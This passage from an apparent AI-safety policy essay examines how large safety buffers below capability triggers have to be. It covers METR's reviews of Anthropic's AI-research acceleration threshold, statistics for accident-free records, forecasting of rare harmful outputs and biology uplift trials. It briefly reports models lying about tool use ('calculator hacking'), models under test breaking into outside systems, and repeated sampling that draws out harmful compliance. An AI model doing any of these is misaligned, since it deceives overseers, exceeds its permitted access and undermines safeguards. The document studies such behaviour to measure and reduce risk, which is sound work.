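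Measurements of a model that already exists can be almost as uncertain. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In a note on the limits of this measure, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than four times the estimate, which is over eight months of progress if time horizons double every four months. A developer worried about models with a 20-hour time horizon could not have safely assumed that this one fell short of it.

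Safeguard failures are harder to express as a distance, but the time a developer takes to notice them is a good starting point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months, and that Anthropic has since downgraded the safety verdict it gave itself in February. The gap affected contractors and not the general public, which limits the harm it could have done. But if effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, it grows about 7.5-fold in eleven months. To have time to find such a gap before its models reached the feared level, a developer would need a buffer of that size for this purpose alone, or a much faster way of finding gaps.

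### A sixfold buffer with tests every fourfold

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the best worked example because it gave numbers for both the buffer and the testing interval. The unit was effective compute, which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as how much more computation the developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's methods.

Suppose a model scores just below the trigger. The feared level is six times further on in effective compute, and the next test comes after a fourfold rise. Just before that test, the developer has used up four of the six:

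6 / 4 = 1.5

A factor of 1.5 then has to cover everything else, including training that continues during the next test. At ninefold growth a year, a month of testing uses up a factor of 1.2, which leaves 1.25 for poor elicitation, wrong forecasts and failed safeguards.

The policy also required a test every three months, which helps when growth is steady. The table shows how much of a sixfold buffer remains after different intervals.

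| Time since last test | Growth at normal pace | Buffer left | Growth at double pace | Buffer left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 months | 3 | 2 | 9 | none |

If the pace doubled, the fourfold rule would require a test after about four months, before the sixfold buffer ran out. The calendar rule gives less protection against a single large training run that advances a model substantially in a few weeks.

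Elicitation can use up far more than 1.5. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, surveys techniques that improve a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and ways of choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, the team estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

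If someone discovers a fivefold improvement the day after a test, the buffer shrinks from sixfold to 1.2-fold. Ordinary training, at ninefold growth a year, would use up the rest in a month. Just before the next test, after a fourfold rise from training, the model would be at 20 times the trigger point (4 × 5), more than three times the feared level. To absorb a fivefold gain, Anthropic would have needed either a 20-fold buffer or a test after every 1.2-fold rise. A 20-fold improvement would use up the sixfold buffer immediately.

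This overstates the danger for a careful tester, who already uses the known techniques. Only techniques that the tester missed, or that nobody had yet invented, use up the buffer. But Anthropic admitted that some early tests left out step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of many answers, both of which are the kind of technique that Davidson's team surveyed. The survey's estimates also came from published benchmark results, not new experiments, and a technique that helps with mathematics may do little for laboratory planning. But even a twofold gain takes the model to eight times the trigger point before the next test.

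Later techniques changed the pace of progress as well as the level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models trained to reason before answering showed a one-off jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several different curves fitted the data well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Within a few months, developers had let models compute for longer before answering, trained them more heavily after the initial training run, and had them write out their reasoning. Epoch does not express the jump as a multiple of training computation, and part of it comes from new training rather than better use of an old model. Still, a developer that had sized its buffer in early 2024 from the techniques then known would have left no room for this jump.

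### The threshold for doubling the pace of research

The second example is a buffer missing from Anthropic's policy, which has no warning trigger below its threshold for an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress. According to Zinner, the policy compares the current pace with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help.

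Measurement was already a problem in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that called the danger from automated research very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was too weak to establish it. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR asked for a larger survey and for indicators that would show a change earlier.

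Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. In it, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. By then, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models scored too close to the top of the company's best tests of research tasks for the tests to show further improvement. Anthropic was less certain about the factor of 2 in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

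On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it might imminently meet the threshold. Three days later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures for one indicator. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

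On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covers a single model and the later one covers the direction of the company's research.

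Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and reads the public evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

### How low a trigger would have to be

The measurement is far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR spent eleven weeks on a wider study of the company, and its main public evidence was an index that combines results from many benchmarks. By Brinsa's account, scores on the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for errors in the models' scores. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all the evidence, most of the team settled on about 2 and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

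Suppose Anthropic had wanted to be 95% confident, when an estimate was just below its warning trigger, that the true figure had not passed 2. The upper end of the interval, 2.8, is 1.47 times the estimate of 1.9. If the interval is a 90% one, there is a 5% chance that the true figure is above its upper end, so the trigger must be 2 divided by 1.47, or 1.36. If it is a 95% interval, that chance is only 2.5%, so the trigger can be slightly higher, at 1.44.

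The table repeats the calculation for METR's other ranges. The last row combines the score errors with the choice of assumptions, as the reliability index combines the scatter in strength and load.

| Uncertainty included | Range | Trigger if the range holds 95% | Trigger if it holds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 around 1.9 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| METR team's overall judgement | 1.3 to 3 around 2 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
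| Score errors and choice of assumptions | 1.5 to 2.8 and 1.1 to 2.9 around 1.9 | 1.24 | 1.13 |

The last two rows are less rigorous than the first, because neither a team's sense of what would surprise it nor a spread of alternative estimates is a true confidence interval. But all the answers are well below 2. If the 1.97 estimate had errors like those in the first row, the true figure was almost as likely to be above 2 as below it.

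A trigger as low as 1.13 would go off too often. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier training after the initial run were introduced. Every trigger in the table would have fired, even though AI was doing much less of the research then, and staff would have had to work out that AI was not the cause. Such false alarms are tolerable if the trigger only leads to more measurement, but not if it stops a training run.

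The size of a measured acceleration depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, almost all of which came after the acceleration Epoch found. Compared with the two years before April 2024, recent progress might be about 3.6 times as fast (1.9 × 1.9), though the two figures come from different sets of models. Anthropic compares against the fastest earlier period, which is sensible if the aim is to isolate AI's effect. But a developer could also hide an acceleration by choosing a faster baseline, so a reviewer should check that the baseline stays the same from one report to the next.

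### Why the evidence arrives late

Benchmark scores lag behind research, because the work behind an improvement is finished before the improvement appears in the scores. A change in the pace of improvement takes even longer to detect, because it can only be seen across several models in a row. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

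Outsiders see the evidence later still. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than any it sold and did not plan to release it. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz traces the effect on published estimates of the speed-up. Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in late September, a later document implied about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

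The trigger has to allow for this delay as well. In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, which is growth of about 6% a month. A figure that is three months old would be about 16% too low, so the trigger would have to fall from 1.44 to 1.21, or from 1.36 to 1.14. Halving the delay would undo about half of this reduction, and may be easier than making the benchmarks more precise.

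Leading indicators, such as how quickly staff work, change earlier but need converting. Cotra describes a simple model for this. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods, and the discovery of methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computation for experiments. If experiments get no extra computation, the model amounts to:

pace of progress = (1 − s) + s × √L

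Here L is how much faster researchers work and s is the share of normal progress that comes from better methods. If s is between a half and two thirds, researchers have to work six to nine times faster to double the pace of progress. Cotra thinks the speed-up needed may now be nearer ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. A trigger set at 1.4 times the normal pace corresponds to researchers working about 2.6 to 3.2 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speed-up would make progress 1.75 times faster, while the formula gives 1.5 to 1.7.

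Measuring L is the hard part. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes from the same code figures that coding tools alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

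Controlled experiments have not settled how AI affects programmers' speed. METR found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) said in a February update that programmers were probably faster with AI by then, but that its new data were very weak evidence of how much faster. Lower pay had changed who took part, and METR could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

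An earlier trigger would have been useful even with measurements this poor. At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for insider threats, human or AI. Such monitoring takes time to build, and when the company declared the threshold met, it said it was still evaluating the implications. Its own estimate for September was 1.5 or more, so a trigger at 1.4 would have required it to begin that work by then.

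### When a buffer may shrink

Both examples lead to the rule that a buffer may shrink as fast as its measured parts do, but its unmeasured parts give no grounds for reducing it.

The manager who wants to move a trigger from 50 to 70, when the feared level is 80, starts with a buffer of 30 points. Suppose 10 of those points cover the progress models make between quarterly tests, 12 cover weak elicitation, and 8 cover error in the experts' estimate of where danger begins. If the manager pays for better elicitation, and a second team can then add only 4 points to the first team's score instead of 12, the trigger can move to 58. If the developer also tests every month, without letting the quality of the tests fall, the allowance for progress drops from 10 points to about 3, and the trigger can move to 65. The last 5 points would have to come out of the allowance for the experts' error, which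 nobody has studied, so the trigger stays at 65. Even that may be too high, because the original 30 points included nothing for safeguards that fail.

Adding up the parts like this assumes that everything goes wrong together. A developer with enough data can treat the errors as scatter instead, as structural engineers do. For a buffer measured in effective compute, one version is:

buffer = test interval × average missed gain × e^(1.64 × √(a² + b²))

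The average missed gain is the factor by which elicitation usually falls short. The scatter in that shortfall is a, and the scatter in forecasts of how a larger model will perform is b. A scatter of 0.5 means results are typically off by a factor of about 1.6, and 0.2 means a factor of about 1.2. The multiplier 1.64 gives 95% confidence. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Test interval | Average missed gain | a | b | Buffer needed |
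|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 23 |
| Better forecasts | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 19 |
| Tests twice as often | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11 |
| Better elicitation | 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 |

Better forecasts help least here, because the scatter in elicitation is larger. Testing twice as often halves the buffer, and better elicitation cuts it by slightly more than half. The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. If the same optimistic staff produce both, the errors tend to occur together, and the starting buffer rises from 23 to 35.

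The rule also requires a buffer to grow when its parts grow. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. If b doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 because the best tests have saturated, the starting buffer rises from 23 to 38. A developer that keeps its old trigger in those conditions has loosened its policy, even though the policy's text is the same.

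### The objection that the numbers are too rough

A critic could reply that this arithmetic is false precision. METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, fits METR's graph quite well with a single jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't choose between these readings. The second decimal place in a trigger of 1.36 has no meaning. The formula for the buffer also leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of, as Moisseiff's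 calculations did at Tacoma.

The critic is right about the decimals, and nobody should use a calculation like this to argue for moving a trigger from 1.36 to 1.40. In practice, a manager can also adjust the formula's inputs until it produces the answer he wants, and a committee may find that number harder to reject than an opinion.

But some conclusions hold across the whole range of estimates. Every version of the second calculation puts the trigger below 1.5, so a company that waits until it measures 2 has no buffer. In the first example, the sixfold buffer fails by the next test if later elicitation gains exceed 1.5. Even if Davidson's team overestimated the typical gain threefold, the buffer would still be too small. A developer can also use rough estimates to decide what to measure next. In the table above, a month of work on elicitation is likely to be more useful than a month of work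 on forecasts.

Uncertainty in the estimates should therefore count against reducing the buffer. If the second team beats the first by 4 points on one model and 9 on another, the allowance for elicitation should be at least 9 points until there are more results. Without an estimate, the decision still depends on somebody's view of how large the errors are, but a reviewer cannot check that view.

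## What a record without accidents can prove

The manager who wants to raise the trigger can also point to his three years without an attack. Statisticians can calculate which failure rates such a record rules out. A fairly short record without failures can rule out a high rate, but ruling out a low rate takes a very long record. Both conclusions require the past trials to resemble the next one.

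### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failure, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit for p with 95% confidence, an analyst looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

When a series of trials produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were higher, at least one failure would very probably have happened already. The limit is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.01% after 30,000. Making the limit ten times lower always takes ten times as many trials.

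A developer that counts each model generation as one trial will have very few trials. For ten generations without a catastrophe, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 30% per generation, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), gives 26%. The record is compatible with a one-in-four chance of catastrophe in each generation. If the manager counts his three quiet years as three trials, the limit is 63% a year. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 quiet years.

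The actual risk could be far below these limits, or even zero. The record is also evidence against extreme pessimism. If each generation had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten in a row without one would happen only about once in 1,000 tries.

### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft, because regulators wanted catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems were so expensive that testers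 could rarely run more than ten.

Some engineers hoped to save time by measuring how quickly a program improved as they fixed it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But common bugs show up early and the remaining ones hardly ever appear, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

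Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a clean test if she knew almost nothing about the system beforehand. If she begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the result is simple:

chance of no failure in the next period = past clean time / (past clean time + next period)

After a period without accidents, the odds of another equally long one are therefore only even. By this formula, the manager's three quiet years give a 50% chance of three more and a 9% chance of thirty more. Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, but the formula shows how much confidence the record alone supports.

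Regulators can limit how much reliability anyone may claim. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety systems.

### How prior knowledge changes the answer

Airliners fly safely with software that nobody tested for a million years. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation. By checking the design thoroughly, engineers gain some confidence, P, that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If it does contain one, it has some chance q of failing on each flight. The chance of completing n flights safely is then:

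P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n

Only the second part shrinks as the flights add up. If P is 90% and the software has just completed a period without accidents, the chance that it will complete another equally long period without one is at least 97%, whatever the value of q. An observer who started from near ignorance could claim only a 50% chance.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of fault-free software is a model that lacks the dangerous ability and so can't help anyone build a weapon, however many people ask. If the danger begins at a score of about 80, good capability tests can justify a high P for a model that scores 40, but a lower P for one that scores 65. If the manager moves the trigger to 70, models that score around 65 will run without the stronger protections, and a clean record will be less reassuring because the prior knowledge behind it is weaker.

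What people should conclude from a record without accidents depends heavily on what they believed at the start. Suppose a developer's models and safeguards are either sound, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, or flawed, with a 1 in 5 chance. The table, which uses invented figures, shows how three years without a catastrophe would change three different starting beliefs.

| Chance of a flaw at the start | Chance of a flaw after three quiet years | Chance of catastrophe in the fourth year |
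|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The quiet years cut the estimated chance of a flaw by a third to a half. The figures in the final column still differ more than thirtyfold, depending on the starting belief. A quiet record is weaker evidence when the feared event is rarer. If a flawed arrangement had a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe each year, three quiet years would lower a 10% estimated chance of a flaw only to 9.5%.

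Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at larger scale. In their example, an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours without a failure that a program has an even chance of running for a million must have believed at the start that the chance was about 46%.

A strong prior therefore needs its own evidence. The aviation standard that Rushby and colleagues discuss lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, such as being able to trace every requirement to the code. An assessor may still struggle to turn such checks into a full set of probabilities. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses a method that needs only a statement the assessor can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement.

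This caution limits how much testing a prior can replace. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as those drivers. If engineers were already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than them, it would still need 69 million miles.

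Regulators can also require confidence in only a short period at a time. According to Rushby and colleagues, a new airliner might make 1,000 test flights before approval, though the type may eventually make a hundred million or more. The regulator only needs confidence in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

A record without accidents is a weaker guide to the future when use grows quickly, as Bishop and colleagues show for fleets of cars. If the use of AI models tripled every year, next year's use would be about double all the use so far. An observer who started out knowing almost nothing about the risk would then put the chance of another year without accidents at only one in three.

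### When past trials count

All these calculations assume that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a forecast from past products can go wrong because the sample may be too small, or because the new product may not belong to the group the sample came from. More data help only with the first problem. For software, they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two products are.

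Steel beams come close to meeting this condition, but AI models don't. Each generation differs from the last in what it can do, people put it to new uses, and attackers have had longer to learn what works.

The limit of 26% for ten clean generations assumed that each had the same chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance instead doubled with every generation, the early ones would have been so safe that their clean records would provide almost no evidence about the latest one. The 95% limit for the tenth generation would then be 86%. Better safeguards could offset the growth in ability and keep the risk constant, but the developer would need evidence of that beyond the clean record.

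Even a mild change in conditions can remove most of the value of past trials. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven safely through a city's winter and is about to drive there in summer. The car, its software and the roads stay the same, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. More winter data helps less and less, because the assessor's doubt about how the two seasons compare remains.

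An AI developer usually starts from a weaker position, because it builds each new model to be more capable than the last and so can't assume that the new one is no more dangerous. It would have to show that the added ability doesn't matter for the harm in question, or that its safeguards have improved enough to offset it.

### What billions of uses can show

The best reply is that generations of models have a lot in common. Developers train them with similar methods, and millions of people use each new model for much the same tasks as the last one. If each use counts as a trial, there are billions of trials. By the rule of three, a billion uses without a catastrophe would put the limit on the risk at 3 in a billion per use.

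OpenAI researchers tested part of this argument in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real conversations with an older model, removed the model's last answer and had a newer model answer instead. They used how often the newer model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as producing sexual content or lying about its use of tools, to forecast its behaviour after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

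The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. Both results support the reply, since they mean a developer can learn a lot about a new model's everyday faults from the use of an old one.

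The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which OpenAI's researchers think they can largely fix.

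A rare catastrophe is harder to forecast. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, it would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. They add that old conversations may not bring out dangers that come from abilities only the new model has.

Most everyday uses of an AI model don't test whether it could help cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one use in 10 million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. A billion uses then contain 100 attempts, and if none succeeded, the upper limit on the chance of success, at 95% confidence, is about 3% per attempt. If 90 of those attempts involved older models that lacked the necessary ability, only ten count, and the limit rises to 26%. These figures are invented, but any developer that cites billions of uses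 should estimate how many of them tested the danger.

Some of those ten may also not have finished. A person who received useful help last spring may need another year to act on it. A developer can count a faulty answer the day the model gives it, but the absence of attacks is evidence only about attempts that have had time to succeed or fail.

### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to an accident but didn't, such as two aircraft passing too close to each other. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can give information sooner.

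Suppose a system has completed 300 trials with no disasters and three near misses. From the disasters alone, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is 1%. The same limit on the near-miss rate is about 2.6%. If one near miss in 100 turns into a disaster, the limit on the disaster rate falls to 0.026%, but if one in ten does, it falls only to 0.26%. The limit therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which someone has to estimate.

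Bishop and colleagues identify this link between warning signs and accidents as the main difficulty for driverless cars, where engineers count events such as a human driver having to take over. Aviation investigators can compare incidents with accidents. Airlines have had to report serious incidents for decades, and accident rates have fallen throughout that time, though other improvements also contributed.

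An AI developer can't calculate the ratio of near misses to catastrophes for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. It can break the path to harm into steps and measure the early ones, such as how often someone gets past the misuse filters and how often the model then gives an answer that experts consider useful. It would still have to rely on judgement for the last steps, from a useful answer to a working weapon. A developer may therefore be able to show that a near-miss rate has halved without knowing how much risk remains.

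Near misses also need careful recording. Bishop and colleagues point out that safety analysts would like to count every failure that could have caused an accident, but often can count only serious accidents because those are what the logs contain. A developer that starts monitoring more closely will find more near misses even if its models have become safer. It should define a near miss in advance and report how much activity it examined, so that a reviewer can compare rates instead of totals.

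People can also misread a near miss as proof that the margin works. The Tacoma bridge moved for four months without serious damage, and the 2026 cases in which models under test broke into outside systems caused no catastrophe. Both are evidence that something unexpected can happen, but a count of disasters would omit them.

### Forecasting from the worst observed cases

A developer can also learn from answers that were nearly harmful. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone asks again, because its answers vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. For the most resistant model,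 the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to predict failures that their tests were too small to contain. For each test question, they estimated the chance that the model would give a harmful answer. They then took the ten questions with the highest chances and measured how quickly the worst case grew as they considered more questions. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests a regular pattern:

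log(1/p) ≈ C × n^(−k)

Here p is the chance of a harmful answer to the worst of n questions, and C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest cases. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies log(1/p) by the same factor, which is one half in the invented example below.

| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one | How the developer knows |
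|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer that asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly see no failures. With the forecast, it would learn that a set of 100,000 questions probably contains one that causes a failure about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 questions for each. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including test sets as small as 100 questions, 72% were that close. The average error across these settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been wrong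 by factors of thousands. These large errors were mostly in forecasts of very small probabilities. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, though a model could give the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer. They altered a copy of the model so that it complied with harmful requests more often, then corrected mathematically for the alteration. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. It also relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model can be wrong.

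In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, without access to the model's internals. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages, the event has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. They studied excessively long and repetitive answers using artificial prompts, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how often real users would see such behaviour.

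The choice of questions affects all these estimates. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could raise the chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. Jones and colleagues assumed that questions in real use would come from the same source as the test questions, and they forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. But a determined attacker changes his questions after each refusal, and a popular model may answer a million times as many questions as a test contains.

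Within those limits, a developer can use such a forecast to estimate how often a particular model will give harmful answers it can already give. If the next model can supply a laboratory step that the current one can't, the developer has to measure the worst cases again on the new model before using the results to justify a smaller safety buffer.

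## Evidence about misuse from human trials and safeguard tests

The manager's trigger stopped at 65 because nobody had checked the experts' estimate that danger begins at a score of 80. Researchers can check it by testing whether novices with a model get further in a laboratory than novices without one. They call this gain *uplift*, the amount by which a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. A developer can also pay people to attack its safeguards and record how long they take to get through. Both kinds of evidence exist for biological weapons or cyberattacks, but so far they support a smaller buffer only weakly, or only for a few months.

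### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

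Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

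Four novices with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Models might therefore have cut the success rate from 6.6% to a quarter of that, or raised it to about 17%. A trial needs roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from so low a rate. With 77 in each group, it would miss a doubling more often than not.

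Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they took about six days less. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all five tasks, and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

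The 2025 trial probably rules out a fivefold uplift for the models and the kind of people it tested. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found uplift that large, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A developer that had set its buffer to guard against such an effect from those models could reasonably have used the result to shrink that buffer.

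The same data would not support shrinking the buffer if the policy treated a twofold uplift as the danger point. The best estimate is 1.42, but the interval reaches 2.62, so the models might already have passed that point. If the estimate stayed the same, lowering the top of the interval to 2 would take about three times as many participants, and probably more kinds of task.

A reviewer should compare the top of the interval with the danger point and ignore whether the trial found a statistically significant difference. Small trials rarely find one, so letting developers shrink their buffers after any null result would encourage them to run small trials. Requiring the top of the interval to fall below the danger point gives them a reason to run large trials instead.

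Trial results also go out of date quickly. This trial began on 26 June 2025, and its results came out nearly eight months later, on 18 February 2026. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the earlier examples, it would have grown about fourfold by then. If the trial had shown that the tested models were sixfold short of the danger point in effective compute, new models would, at that rate, have reached that point about two months after publication. Uplift may rise more slowly than compute, but the developer would have to show this with a new trial.

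Some of the obstacles participants faced in 2025 are likely to shrink as models improve. The models often gave people wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which made the DNA task especially hard. Participants' manual skill may improve more slowly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

### Written tests and expert users

Results from trials on a computer are much more alarming than results from trials in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers ten people without scientific training, who answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds, who did coding tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is as high as the top of the laboratory one, though answering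 questions accurately is different from succeeding at laboratory work.

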